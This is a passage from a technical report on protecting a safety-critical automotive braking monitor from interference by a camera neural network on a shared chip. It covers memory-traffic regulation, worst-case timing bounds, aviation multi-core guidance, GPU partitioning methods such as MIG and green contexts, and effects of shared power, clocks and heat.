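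A carmaker therefore cannot treat MPAM support as evidence of isolation. The chip may divide the cache but not the memory bandwidth, or limit the cores but not the GPU. Some limits may apply only while another partition is competing for the resource. The carmaker has to check for each of these gaps on the specific chip.

### Shaping traffic on the interconnect

Another option is to put a small regulator between each initiator and the interconnect. This works for GPUs and DMA engines as well as cores, and it does not depend on their software. The regulator that Benz and colleagues designed does three things:

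- It splits long bursts into shorter ones, so that a core does not have to wait for 256 words before its next turn.
- It holds back a write until all the data for that piece has arrived, so that a slow initiator cannot reserve the write channel and leave it idle.
- It gives each initiator a budget of bytes for each period, and cuts the initiator off when the budget runs out. Hardware does the counting, so periods can be as short as a few hundred clock cycles.

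Splitting every burst into single words raised the core's speed from 1% to 68% of normal. Giving the core a larger budget, at the accelerator's expense, raised this to 95%. But when the data came from DRAM through a shared cache, splitting bursts raised the core's speed only from 4% to 23% of normal for the largest data set. The accelerator was still evicting the core's data from the cache, which a regulator on the interconnect cannot prevent.

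The length of the period also matters. A budget of 800 bytes every 200 cycles allows the same average traffic as one of 6,400 bytes every 1,600 cycles, but with the longer period an accelerator can use its whole 6,400-byte budget at once and delay other traffic. Benz and colleagues found that a core that transferred data every 200 cycles ran best when the period was also 200 cycles. A shorter period began to interrupt the core's own transfers.

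They also tested the regulator with neural network inference on two accelerators. A program that controls a car's electric windows ran up to 9.7 times slower alongside the inference, and the regulator restored the program to 99% of its normal speed. A lift controller, which mostly does arithmetic, did not slow down. This is consistent with the formula for T, in which a program that rarely waits for memory loses little speed even when s is large.

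### Garofalo's two experiments

Garofalo and colleagues built a similar regulator into their research chip and combined it with other forms of partitioning. They ran two experiments with quite different workloads.

In the first case, a processor core read external memory through a shared cache while a DMA engine copied data from the same memory, which caused the 225-fold slowdown mentioned earlier. The regulator cut the latency by a factor of 44.4, but it was still about five times as long as when the task ran alone. Reserving more than half of the cache for the task then raised its performance to 75% of what it achieved alone. The table applies the same ratios to the braking monitor.

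| Protection | Latency compared with running alone | T at the same value of s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 times | 542 ms |
| Traffic shaping | About 5.1 times | 13.8 ms |
| Traffic shaping and cache partition | About 1.3 times | 4.8 ms |

The last column is only an illustration, but it shows how a 44-fold improvement could still leave the monitor too slow. Only both measures together brought the waiting time below the limit of 3.5.

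The second experiment used two accelerators and no processor core. One ran a time-critical calculation in a mode where its cores check each other. The other ran a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in many neural networks. Both moved data in and out of the same on-chip memory. The time-critical calculation slowed by a factor of 12.2. Traffic shaping restored 95% of its performance but slowed the matrix multiplication.

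Then Garofalo and colleagues placed the two accelerators' data in separate memory banks, each with its own connection. Each calculation now ran as fast as it did alone, and no budget was necessary because the two no longer competed.

This is the strongest result of the two experiments, but it applies only to 1 MB of on-chip memory. Garofalo and colleagues did not show full isolation for external DRAM, and they did not test a real camera network beside a monitor. For the example car, this is another reason to keep the obstacle list in on-chip memory, ideally in a private bank. Moving more of the monitor's code and data there would leave less of the 2.4 ms exposed to the network.

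### What measurements can miss

A team that tests only whether the monitor's decisions are correct will not notice contention. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) demonstrates this with an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller relative of the AGX Orin. The classifier had to produce a result every 100 ms. When it ran on the processor cores of an otherwise idle chip, it took 14.5 ms on average. Under combined processor load, memory use, Bluetooth connections and disk writes, the average rose to 104 ms, and the slowest 1% of runs took over 165 ms. The outputs stayed the same, so an accuracy test would not have detected the slowdown.

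The same classifier took about 10.6 ms on the GPU under every load, but the comparison with the cores doesn't establish that the GPU isolates a program from its neighbours. The two versions used different software and numerical precision, and Swami included image preparation in the GPU's time but not in the cores' time. Much of the load also competed directly for processor time, so the experiment does not show how much of the delay came from memory. Swami separately tested the GPU version alongside other GPU programs, but not under an attack on a single memory bank. Swami acknowledges that isolation alone cannot explain the difference between the two versions.

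The experiment is more useful for showing that a low average run time doesn't rule out missed deadlines. With the processor only 25% loaded, the classifier took 33 ms on average, a third of the 100 ms available. But the slowest 1% of runs took over 111 ms, so at ten runs a second the classifier would miss a deadline about every ten seconds.

A later run could be slower than the slowest one seen in testing. An analysed bound is the longest delay that the rules of the hardware permit, calculated from those rules. Suppose the monitor's 2.4 ms of waiting consists of 24,000 consecutive accesses of 100 ns each. In the worst case, each of the network's requests ahead of the monitor's in the same bank needs a different row and adds 60 ns.

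| Network requests ahead of every monitor access | Time per access | s | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ns | 1 | 4.0 ms |
| 4 | 340 ns | 3.4 | 9.8 ms |
| 5 | 400 ns | 4 | 11.2 ms |
| 32 | 2,020 ns | 20.2 | 50.1 ms |

The team might test the car for months and never see the monitor take longer than 7 ms, even though a run could take 50 ms on this chip. Perhaps no real network would ever put 32 requests ahead of every access, but the team cannot prove this from the tests. The true bound could also be higher than 50 ms, because a controller that serves requests to open rows first may let later requests go ahead of the monitor's.

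### Calculating a bound from a budget

An enforced budget for the network's accesses makes the calculation much more useful. The monitor can tolerate 6 ms of delay in each run, which is 100,000 delays of 60 ns. If each of the network's accesses can delay the monitor only once, the network can be allowed up to 100,000 accesses during those 10 ms.

If the hardware renews the budget every millisecond, a 10 ms run can overlap 11 of these periods, so the budget must be about 9,000 accesses per period. At 64 bytes per access, that is roughly 580 MB/s. As long as the hardware enforces this limit on everything except the monitor, the monitor finishes in time whatever the network does.

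Sullivan and colleagues' regulator counts only reads from DRAM, but each read may lead to a later write if the program changes the data in the cache. To allow for these writes, the developer would have to halve the budget to about 290 MB/s. DRAM also cannot serve requests during its regular refreshes, so a real analysis has to subtract that time too.

The camera's images alone use 240 MB/s if the DMA engine writes each one to DRAM and the GPU reads it once. That leaves 50 MB/s for the weights and intermediate results, or 2.5 MB per image, which is very little for a camera network. A simple limit on total traffic can therefore give a sound bound, but the limit is often so low that sharing the chip is pointless. Separate budgets for each bank may help, though the developer has to analyse them again for a monitor that uses many banks. Giving the monitor its own memory is easier to justify, because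 it removes most of the 24,000 accesses from the calculation.

### Guidance from aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) provides guidance for aircraft computers whose cores share resources. Its American counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), has nearly identical objectives. Neither applies to cars, but both address contention more directly than Annex D of ISO 26262 does.

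The central term is "interference channel", which EASA defines as any property of the platform that may cause interference between programs or tasks. This definition does not require a failure, so it avoids the dispute over whether overload counts as a cascading failure.

For the two highest levels of software, the developer has to identify the interference channels and verify that the chosen protection works against each one. The developer also has to show that the programs' combined demand does not exceed what the chip can supply, and EASA specifies that this must hold in worst-case scenarios. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a team would pass this check easily if it compared the demand with the peak rate of 204.8 GB/s. If the team cannot show how the requests spread over the banks, it is safer to compare the demand with the guaranteed rate of about 1 GB/s.

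EASA's rules for the worst-case execution time depend on the protection:

- If the platform has robust partitioning in both time and resources, the developer may determine the time for each program separately.
- Without this, the developer may still do so for a particular program after showing that the design mitigates interference with it.
- In all other cases, the developer should determine the time by analysis and confirm it with tests on the real chip, while all the other software runs in its final configuration.

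The last rule would be a heavy burden for the example car's team, because every new version of the camera network changes the final configuration. An enforced budget or private memory would let the team rely on the second rule instead.

The guidance is less clear about GPUs, because it could be read as exempting all of them. EASA exempts cores that are connected only by conventional data buses and do not share memory, caches or an interconnect, and says this includes cores that act only as graphics processors under the control of another core. Exempting a GPU that uses the same DRAM as the monitor would make little sense, since shared memory is one of the things that rule out the exemption. The objective on interference channels also covers "any other shared resources", and EASA's definition of a hardware component includes any hardware that can access those resources independently. A carmaker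 that borrows the method should therefore list traffic from the GPU and the DMA engines among the interference channels, and test the monitor while both generate their worst-case traffic.

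## Sharing a GPU or neural accelerator

So far the braking monitor has run only on processor cores. Suppose its developers have it check the camera network's path against lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and run the heaviest part of that check on the GPU. The monitor then has to wait for the GPU as well as for DRAM, possibly behind the network it is supposed to check.

A GPU may also serve networks with different ratings, such as an ASIL B lane-keeping network and the QM camera network, or run an ensemble, in which several networks examine the same image and vote. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) aim to run the whole ensemble on one GPU because the usual alternative is to double or triple the hardware. Voting can correct a wrong answer from one network, but it can't help if the GPU stops, because all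 the networks stop with it.

### How work reaches a GPU

NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*, a guide to an older version of its vehicle software, explains how programs take turns. In outline:

1. A program on a processor core asks the driver to run a kernel, which here means a function that runs on the GPU and has nothing to do with the Linux kernel.
2. The driver puts the commands in a queue called a channel.
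3. The GPU goes through an ordered list of channels, the runlist, to find work. A high-priority channel appears on the list several times, so its turn comes round more often.
4. The GPU spreads the kernel's threads over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are groups of arithmetic units with some memory of their own.
5. When the channel has used up its timeslice, the GPU tries to switch to the next one.

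Switching programs is harder on a GPU than on a CPU core. A CPU core can switch after almost any instruction because it has only a few registers to save. A GPU may be running thousands of threads, each with its own registers. To switch programs, it can either let the running kernel finish or stop it partway and save all these registers to memory. NVIDIA recommends always allowing low-priority programs to be stopped partway, since nobody can predict how long their kernels will run.

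NVIDIA also gives a formula for the longest time a high-priority program should have to wait:

wait = (h − 1) × t<sub>high</sub> + t<sub>low</sub> + t<sub>switch</sub> + t<sub>reset</sub>

Here h is the number of high-priority programs and t<sub>high</sub> is the timeslice of each. The low-priority program may use its timeslice, t<sub>low</sub>, and then has until t<sub>switch</sub> to give up the GPU. If it doesn't, the system resets its channel, which takes t<sub>reset</sub>. With NVIDIA's values of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5 ms for these last three times, a single high-priority program waits up to 5 ms.

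That is acceptable for a dashboard display that has 16.6 ms to draw each frame, which is the kind of program the guide is meant for. The braking monitor has only 10 ms. If a complete run takes 4 ms on an idle chip, including the GPU work, a 5 ms wait brings it to 9 ms and leaves 1 ms for memory contention and everything else. A second high-priority program with a 2 ms timeslice would bring it to 11 ms, which is too late. The monitor should also send all its GPU work at once. If it sends two batches, with a calculation on the core in between, it may have to wait twice, which could bring the run to 14 ms.

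These limits also depend on who sets the priorities. In this version, a program's priority and timeslice come from environment variables, so a mistake in the camera network's startup script could give the network high priority. A privileged program can set and lock these values for all the others. That program would need the monitor's ASIL D rating, as would whatever manages the runlist. In another older release, NVIDIA had the hypervisor manage runlists and recover channels, which is better than having the network's Linux guest do it.

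### Resets

Resetting a channel affects only the program that owns it. A more serious fault may leave the whole GPU unresponsive or crash the driver that all its users share. The driver then has to restart the GPU, and every program loses its work and has to set itself up again. A fault caused by the network can therefore make the monitor fail even if the network never touches the monitor's memory or exceeds its own timeslice.

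DriveOS 7.2.5, NVIDIA's current software for its automotive chip Thor, has recovery mechanisms that NVIDIA says help applications keep running without a system reboot. NVIDIA's announcement does not give a recovery time, so a developer would have to measure it on the chip, with the monitor's software reloading, and compare it with the fault-tolerant time interval.

### Accelerators that cannot stop partway

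Neural accelerators can be harder to interrupt than GPUs. In *MESC*, Guan, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured how long an important task might have to wait behind one with a lower criticality level, which they call a criticality inversion. They used Gemmini, an open-source accelerator from the University of California, Berkeley.

If Gemmini had to finish the whole network first, the wait ranged from tens of thousands of clock cycles to several hundred million. If it could switch between operators (the individual steps of a network), the longest waits were still several million cycles. At 1 GHz, that is several milliseconds, which could use up most or all of the monitor's 6 ms of slack.

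Guan and colleagues redesigned the Gemmini accelerator so that it can switch tasks between instructions. The operating system freezes the queue, lets the instructions already in progress finish, and saves the task's data and most recent settings to DRAM. To resume the task, it reloads the data and settings and sends the remaining instructions again. Switching is faster if the accelerator's internal memory has room for both tasks, because most of the data can stay there. The redesigned accelerator resolved criticality inversions 300 times faster than one that could not be interrupted, with less than 5% overhead.

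The design runs on programmable logic, and a carmaker cannot add it to a chip it has bought. It would also need changes before it could protect a safety monitor. In the published pseudocode, the operating system turns off interrupts and then waits, with no time limit, for the accelerator's current instructions to finish. If one of them never finished, the processor core would hang too. Switching also requires moving data to and from DRAM, so other memory traffic could slow the switch.

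### Four ways to share a GPU

Time-slicing, described above, gives each program the whole GPU in turn. NVIDIA offers three other methods, and Martín and colleagues compare them.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) is software that combines the work of several programs so that their kernels can run at the same time. It makes better use of the GPU and avoids much of the overhead of switching between programs, but it does not reserve any of the GPU for a particular program.

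Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into separate instances. Each instance has a fixed share of compute units, memory and memory bandwidth, according to *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*, documentation for Kubernetes, which assigns programs to servers. The sizes are coarse because the smallest unit on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, is one of seven large clusters of SMs. A program on the A100 also cannot borrow idle units from another instance.

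Green contexts, a newer software method, reserve particular SMs for a program but do not divide the memory system. They allow smaller partitions, with a minimum of four SMs on the Jetson Orin modules and eight on newer designs.

| Method | Compute units | Cache and memory bandwidth | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | All of them, one program at a time | Shared | The system can often reset one channel |
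| MPS | Shared at the same time | Shared | A fatal GPU error in one program can end the others |
| MIG | Separate | Separate on data-centre GPUs | Errors in a program normally stay in its instance |
| Green contexts | Separate | Shared | No added protection |

All four methods still depend on a common driver, and with any of them, a reset of the whole GPU stops every program. Dividing bandwidth among GPU programs also does not protect monitor code that runs on the processor cores.

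### Measurements on three NVIDIA platforms

Martín and colleagues tested these methods with six image-recognition networks. They first ran each network alone and raised the number of images per second until the network took longer than the time available for each image, which is 20 ms at 50 images per second. They then confirmed the highest stable rate in three batches of 1,000 images.

For MIG and green contexts, they repeated this inside one of two equal partitions. Each MIG partition had three of the A100's seven clusters, and each green context had four of the eight SMs on a Jetson Orin Nano. The table gives the highest stable rates in images per second.

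| Network | Whole A100 | MIG partition | Whole Orin Nano | Half the Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Base | 61 | 54 | 58 | 35 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 33 | 18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 | 134 | 79 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 127 | 70 |
| ViT B 16 | 95 | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| ViT L 32 | 55 | 55 | 42 | 24 |

On the Nano, partitioning cut the rates by 38% to 45%. Two copies of ConvNeXt Large in separate halves can still process 36 images a second together, slightly more than one copy on the whole GPU, but the time per image rises from 30 to 56 ms. The camera network in the example car has to produce a path every 50 ms, so a network of this size would be fast enough on the whole GPU but not on half of it.

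The A100 results are harder to interpret. ConvNeXt Large was as fast with three clusters as with all seven, which Martín and colleagues attribute to its large amount of arithmetic. But a network limited by arithmetic should slow down when it loses compute units, and in another of their tests ConvNeXt Large's throughput rose in proportion to the number of clusters. The slowest runs set the stable rate, and something outside the GPU may have determined how slow they were.

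#### Missed time limits

In the main experiment, two processes ran the same network. One ran at its highest stable rate throughout, while the other started at one image a second and gradually sped up. Martín and colleagues counted how often the first process missed its time limit.

On the A100, MIG isolated the processes best overall. With a medium-sized network, the first process missed almost no limits under MIG. MPS was less effective but clearly better than time-slicing. With a large network, the first process began to miss some limits even under MIG as the second sped up. Small networks left much of the GPU idle, so misses were rare with any method, though MIG did slightly worse than the others.

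Green contexts did not isolate the processes on the Orin Nano. The GPU's clock repeatedly fell to about half its maximum speed while the module was using close to 20 W, the most it supports. Martín and colleagues conclude that running both partitions at full load probably took the module to its power limit. Although the processes ran on separate SMs, one could still slow the other by using more power.

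They then moved the test to a Jetson AGX Orin, which has a similar GPU with 16 SMs and can use up to 50 W. They kept four SMs for each process and fixed the clock at 1.02 GHz, the Nano's maximum. The first process now missed very few limits, even when they pushed the second beyond its stable rate. The AGX also has more memory bandwidth, but the drops in clock speed on the Nano make power the most likely explanation for the improvement. When four processes used all 16 SMs, the clock stayed steady and green contexts again worked well. But MPS did about as well with the large network, so this test is weaker evidence that reserving SMs helped.

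The lesson from the Nano for carmakers is to test all partitions at full load at the same time, and to set a clock speed that the chip can sustain under that load. A monitor that takes 4 ms at full speed could take up to 8 ms if the clock it depends on halves, plus any time spent waiting for memory.

The study does not establish a worst case. A monitor that runs every 10 ms would process three batches of 1,000 images in only 30 seconds of driving. The second process ran an ordinary network, and Martín and colleagues did not test a stuck kernel, a driver crash or a program that deliberately overloads the memory. Their results support MIG as a way to reduce interference between working programs, but an ASIL D monitor also needs protection from faulty programs.

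### Does NVIDIA's automotive chip support MIG?

When NVIDIA announced Thor for cars in September 2022, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the chip would support MIG for both graphics and computing, so that entertainment and driver assistance could run in isolation. In NVIDIA's announcement, *NVIDIA DRIVE Thor Strikes AI Performance Balance*, Kani wrote that isolation between domains would let time-critical processes run "without interruption".

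NVIDIA's more recent public documents for the automotive version describe scheduling by priority instead. NVIDIA's (2025) feature list for DriveOS 7.0 includes a hardware scheduler for high-, medium- and low-priority GPU tasks within a single virtual machine. The announcement of version 7.2.5 describes something similar. *Embedded Software Components* (NVIDIA, 2026), the contents page for that version's guide, lists chapters on virtualisation and the GPU but none on MIG. NVIDIA may tell its customers more privately, but a carmaker should not assume from the 2022 announcement that MIG is available.

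A monitor in a separate virtual machine is better protected from Linux, but a scheduler that works within a single virtual machine does not by itself control how two virtual machines share the GPU. NVIDIA says that it developed the automotive Thor platform for ASIL D, but a carmaker cannot infer from this how long one GPU program can delay another.

Jetson Thor, the version of Thor for robots and other machines, now supports MIG. NVIDIA describes two instances, one with 12 SMs and one with 8, each with dedicated compute units, cache and memory bandwidth. It suggests using the smaller one for control, perception or "safety-critical workloads". It promises predictable performance with "minimal interference", which is weaker than a guaranteed limit on interference.

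In its June 2026 release notes, NVIDIA (2026) was more cautious, calling MIG on Jetson Thor a "technology preview" and a work in progress, and recommending only one pair of instance types. NVIDIA also warned that its status tool gives incorrect output when MIG is on, which may explain why the sample output in NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)* shows 6 SMs for the smaller instance. The same output lists no dedicated memory for any instance because all instances share the module's DRAM.

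A user who tested the feature reported several problems in the NVIDIA forum thread *Jetson Thor MIG support*. If a language model was already running on the larger instance, a new program on the smaller one hung during startup, in one attempt for more than 15 minutes. After the user killed the stuck program and stopped the language model, the smaller instance remained unusable until the user deleted and recreated both instances. Turning MIG off and on again required a reboot because the module does not support resetting only the GPU.

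NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the hang with a different program on the larger instance, and suggested that memory settings might be involved. One user's report does not show how common the problem is. But if it occurred in the example car, a monitor that crashed could not restart on its own instance while the camera network was running, which is when the car would need it.

### An aviation model of a shared accelerator

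Aircraft engineers can describe these problems systematically with PML, a modelling language that Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024) apply to chips with accelerators in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*. PML represents a chip as initiators that send requests, targets that respond to them, and transporters, such as the interconnect, that carry them. An analyst can then trace every path and find where the paths of two programs overlap. The study covers how to build such models and includes no measurements.

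A GPU is difficult to model because it is both an initiator and a target for commands from the cores, and its manufacturer may not publish how it assigns threads to SMs. Lesage and colleagues argue that if only one application uses the GPU at a time, the analyst can safely treat the whole GPU as one initiator, because the order of work inside it then doesn't affect the other applications. The chip's configuration has to enforce this restriction.

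If two applications run on the GPU together, this simplification fails. The analyst has to know which SMs each one uses, and which caches and connections they share inside the GPU. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, the older NVIDIA chip in the study, keeping applications on separate SMs relied on undocumented features. That conflicts with aviation guidance, under which developers should use a commercial chip within its manufacturer's specification. NVIDIA now documents green contexts, so this objection is weaker for SMs, but it still applies to the parts of the GPU that green contexts do not divide.

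The software above the accelerator needs the same analysis. Lesage and colleagues point out that the neural processing unit on one NXP chip supports only some of the operations a network may need, and that the software may run the rest on a processor core. In the example car, an update that added an unsupported operation could unintentionally move work from the accelerator to the cores. Fixed core assignments would keep that work away from the monitor.

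Simpler accelerators are easier to justify. NVIDIA has published the hardware design and software of one, the NVDLA, so an analyst can see what each block does. If only the monitor used the NVDLA, the analyst would not have to consider how two applications share it, but the NVDLA would still compete with other initiators for DRAM.

### A monitor without an accelerator

The simplest solution is to run the monitor without an accelerator. The monitor then does not wait in a GPU queue or depend on the GPU driver, and it keeps running while the GPU resets. The developer also does not have to detect wrong results from GPU hardware, which usually does not run in lockstep.

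Such a monitor can still run useful checks on lidar data. Suppose the sensor measures 1.2 million points a second, or 12,000 in each 10 ms period. Checking whether a point lies in the space the car is about to drive through might take 50 simple operations, or 600,000 for all the points in one period. A core that does a billion operations a second finishes these in 0.6 ms. At 16 bytes each, the points take up 192 KB, so they may also fit in on-chip memory.

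But this check only detects that something is in the way. It may be unable to tell exhaust from a solid object, and if it brakes for everything, the car will sometimes brake hard for no reason, which is a hazard on a motorway. It also cannot recognize a red light, so if the network proposes driving through one at an empty junction, the monitor will approve the path. As with the battery model of Skoglund and colleagues, the safety requirements that the monitor cannot cover stay with the network or need another solution.

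A small network on the processor cores could fill some of these gaps. The image classifier that Swami tested was too slow for a check every 10 ms but fast enough for one every 50 ms when it ran on the cores of an otherwise idle chip. Such a network would need its own cores, and there would be the usual difficulty of showing that a neural network meets an ASIL.

For the ASIL D braking monitor, the better design today is to keep the geometric check on its own cores and use the GPU only for additional checks. These could trigger braking, for example when a second network recognises a red light, but could not cancel a braking command from the geometric check. If the GPU was late or had to reset, the car would lose only the additional checks. However, the developer could not count on the GPU checks to meet an ASIL D requirement, and would still have to limit unnecessary braking.

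## Shared power, clocks, heat and silicon

A braking monitor that has its own cores and private memory and does not use the GPU avoids most of the ways the camera network could delay it or corrupt its data. But both programs still run on the same chip, and usually share a power supply and heat sink. A firewall can block writes and a byte budget can limit bursts of traffic, but neither can prevent the supply voltage from falling or the temperature from rising.

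Each of these physical links can carry a cascading failure from the network to the monitor and can expose both to a common cause of failure.

| Link | Cascading failure that starts with the network | Common cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | A burst of GPU work pulls the voltage down, and the monitor's cores make errors | A voltage regulator breaks |
| Clock | The network's driver writes a wrong setting to a shared clock generator | The crystal that times both programs stops |
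| Reset | A hung network triggers a reset of the whole chip | Electrical noise on the reset line restarts everything |
| Power limit | The GPU draws too much power, and the chip slows every core | A faulty power sensor makes the chip slow every core |
| Heat | The GPU heats the chip until the monitor's cores slow down | The cooling fan fails |
| Silicon | A fault in the GPU sends current through the chip and upsets nearby cores | A crack damages both |

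A burst of GPU work may be normal, so the middle column has the same ambiguity as memory traffic. A developer can resolve it in the same way, by setting a hardware-enforced limit on the network's power use.

### Supply droop

The path from a voltage regulator to a chip has some resistance R and some inductance L. Yuzawa and Tomizuka (2026), in *Mitigating Compiler Fusion-Induced Power Bursts in Mobile NPU Inference*, approximate the voltage lost along it as

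ΔV = R × I + L × dI/dt

where I is the current and dI/dt is how fast it changes. Suppose R is 0.5 milliohms, L is 5 picohenries, and a GPU starting a job raises the current by 40 A within 10 ns. The resistance then costs 20 mV and the inductance another 20 mV, which together is 5% of a 0.8 V supply. If the same rise took 100 ns, the inductance would cost only 2 mV. A sudden start is therefore worse than a gradual one.

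Logic gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If a result is not ready when the clock ticks, the core stores a wrong value. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) reports that such errors become exponentially more likely as the voltage margin shrinks. Lockstep cores would probably detect the error, but detection alone does not keep the monitor running.

Some voltage droops stay close to the part of the GPU that caused them. Slower ones affect the whole chip, so they are the greater danger to a monitor on separate cores. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) describes a method for GPUs that predicts and smooths both kinds, and that reduced the worst droop by 31%.

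Yuzawa and Tomizuka replaced a phone's battery with an adjustable supply and ran an image classifier on the phone's neural processing unit. The compiler had merged many of the network's layers into one large block. While this block ran, the current peaked at 3.12 A, with the power draw at 2.6 times its average. Once the supply was down to about 3.45 V, these peaks triggered the phone's low-voltage protection, which cut the clock speed and made the network much slower.

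They then inserted four barriers that stopped the compiler from merging certain layers. The peak fell to 1.94 A, and each image took 4% longer. The network now ran at a stable speed down to about 3.28 V, close to the voltage at which the phone shut down. Across all their tests, the slowdown began at a voltage 147 mV higher for each additional amp of peak current. This is only a correlation from one phone, and a car's power supply is quite different. But in a car too, the peak depends on how the compiler arranges the work. A compiler update could raise the network's peak current without changing any of its weights, and a test of the network's accuracy would not reveal it.

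Separate regulators weaken this link because, as *PDNPulse* (2022) explains, a regulator keeps voltage swings in one part of a board from reaching another. But regulators form a tree, so two of them often draw from the same source further up. Several regulators may also feed one network of wires, and *Power-Integrity Modeling of VR Faults in High-Performance Applications* (2026) warns that a fault in one can then disturb the voltage everywhere.

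### Clocks and resets

A clock can fail without stopping. Texas Instruments' *Failure Mode Distribution (FMD)* (2025) estimates that 40% of the random failures in one automotive clock chip degrade the signal, 30% make the frequency wrong or the timing inaccurate, and 30% stop the clock. The estimate relies partly on engineering judgement, but if it is roughly right, a circuit that only checks for a missing clock would catch less than a third of these failures.

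The monitor cannot detect a slow clock with a timer that uses the same clock. If the clock runs 10% slow, the timer starts the monitor every 11.1 ms but counts 10 ms. The monitor also underestimates the time between two lidar scans by 10%, so it calculates a wrong closing speed for the car ahead. The chip has to compare the clock with an independent one to find the error.

Resets are a problem when the network and the monitor cannot restart separately. If the Linux system running a car's camera network hangs and only a whole-chip reset can recover it, the monitor restarts too. On Martins and Pinto's board, a small real-time guest took 5.7 seconds to start when Linux booted alongside it. If the monitor took as long, a car at 100 km/h would travel 158 metres without it.

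### Power limits

Many chips protect their power supply by slowing down. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin*, the hardware on the 64 GB AGX Orin cuts the clocks of the processor cores and the GPU by 50% for a set period if these and the other main blocks together draw more than 65 W at any instant. On the 16 GB Orin NX in its standard setting, a draw of more than 30 W cuts both clocks by 87.5%. A limit of this kind probably explains the clock drops that Martín and colleagues saw on the Orin Nano.

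NVIDIA explains that a power supply sized for the worst possible load would be large and expensive, so the module handles rare peaks by slowing down. This is sensible for most products but awkward for a safety monitor, because a burst of work on the GPU can slow cores that were using little power themselves. The hardware does not notify the operating system, so the monitor would have to detect the slowdown from its own timing.

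### Heat

*ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) measured how heat spreads on a Jetson AGX Orin, where the CPU cores, GPU and memory share a heat sink. When only the GPU was working, the cores warmed by 0.86 °C for every degree the GPU warmed, so a 40 °C rise in the GPU would heat idle cores by about 34 °C.

They also ran a language model continuously in a chamber at 48 °C. For 22 minutes the clocks held their speed while the temperature rose. At 98.6 °C the module cut the GPU's clock by 6.7%, and a minute and a half later it cut the cores' clock by 3.5%. Further cuts followed during the 150-minute run, and the cores did not return to full speed until after a restart. Some autonomous vehicles carry their computers in the boot, and Lu and colleagues cite temperatures of 61 to 80 °C for compact boots in direct sunlight.

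Cooling can greatly affect performance. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Jetson module running a model that interprets images and text stayed at or below 65 °C. On a Raspberry Pi, the processor cores began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes, too late to show up in a ten-minute test, and the model then produced text about 24% more slowly. When a separate neural accelerator did the work on the Pi, the temperature levelled off at 53 to 55 °C and there was no throttling.

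### When the braking monitor misses its deadline

Suppose heat or a power limit reduces the monitor's clock to a fraction c of its normal speed. Its 1.6 ms of computing then takes 1.6/c, and if other traffic multiplies its waiting time for memory by s, a run takes

T = 1.6/c + 2.4s milliseconds.

At half speed, the computing time doubles to 3.2 ms. The table uses the three levels of hardware throttling in NVIDIA's guide and the 2.25-fold increase in memory access time that Zhang and Ma measured alongside a language model.

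| Clock speed | T with no other traffic | T at s = 2.25 | Largest s that meets the 10 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.0 ms | 7.0 ms | 3.5 |
| One half | 5.6 ms | 8.6 ms | 2.8 |
| One quarter | 8.8 ms | 11.8 ms | 1.5 |
| One eighth | 15.2 ms | 18.2 ms | None |

At an eighth of its normal speed, the monitor is late even if the network generates no traffic, because the computing alone takes 12.8 ms.

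Smaller slowdowns are easier to overlook. Suppose a team tests the monitor on a cool chip under heavy memory traffic, with s at 3, and a run takes 8.8 ms. On a hot chip at half speed with no other traffic, a run takes 5.6 ms. The monitor passes both tests, but if the heavy traffic and the heat occur together, a run takes 10.4 ms and misses the deadline. They are quite likely to occur together, because a busy network causes both.

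The formula also assumes that only the cores slow down. When a Jetson Orin gets hot, its software can also lower the memory clock. In the pessimistic case where all the waiting time doubles, the monitor tolerates an s of only about 1.4, and a run takes 14 ms at an s of 2.25.

### Guard bands, fixed clocks and monitoring circuits

A guard band is extra voltage that keeps the logic working during a droop. According to *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (2026), most of the voltage margin in modern systems is now there to absorb short-term noise. Dynamic power, the power used for switching, rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 5% guard band increases dynamic power by about 10% and produces more heat.

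Fixing the clocks at a speed the chip can sustain removes much of the uncertainty about timing. The 64 GB AGX Orin runs its cores at up to 2.2 GHz without a power budget, but at no more than 1.5 GHz in its 50 W mode. If the monitor's 1.6 ms was measured at 2.2 GHz, it would become 2.35 ms at 1.5 GHz. The extra 0.75 ms is worth accepting for a time that stays the same on a hot day. However, a power mode only sets a maximum speed, and the module can still throttle below it, so the developer also has to show that the network's heaviest load stays within the power and temperature limits.

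Monitoring circuits can detect faults that these measures miss. Texas Instruments' microcontroller manual *Safety Manual for TMS320F2838xD and TMS320F2838xS* (2022) lists an external voltage supervisor, a missing-clock detector, a comparator for two clocks and temperature monitoring. It also includes tests of some of the detectors, since a broken one would give no warning. These circuits are most useful against slow changes. A temperature sensor can give minutes of notice, but a fast voltage droop may be over before software reacts, so the voltage supervisor can only report it or reset the core.

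Designers must choose how the car responds to a temperature warning. NVIDIA's *Thermal Management* (2026), part of the DriveOS guide, states that safety builds do not support hardware-based thermal throttling. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown*, an overheating chip does not shut itself down by default either, and only notifies its Hardware Safety Manager, a block that collects error signals. The monitor is therefore safe from sudden slowdowns caused by hardware throttling, but something else has to prevent the chip from overheating. In the example car, software with the same rating as the monitor could pause the camera network at one temperature and begin a safe stop at a higher one.

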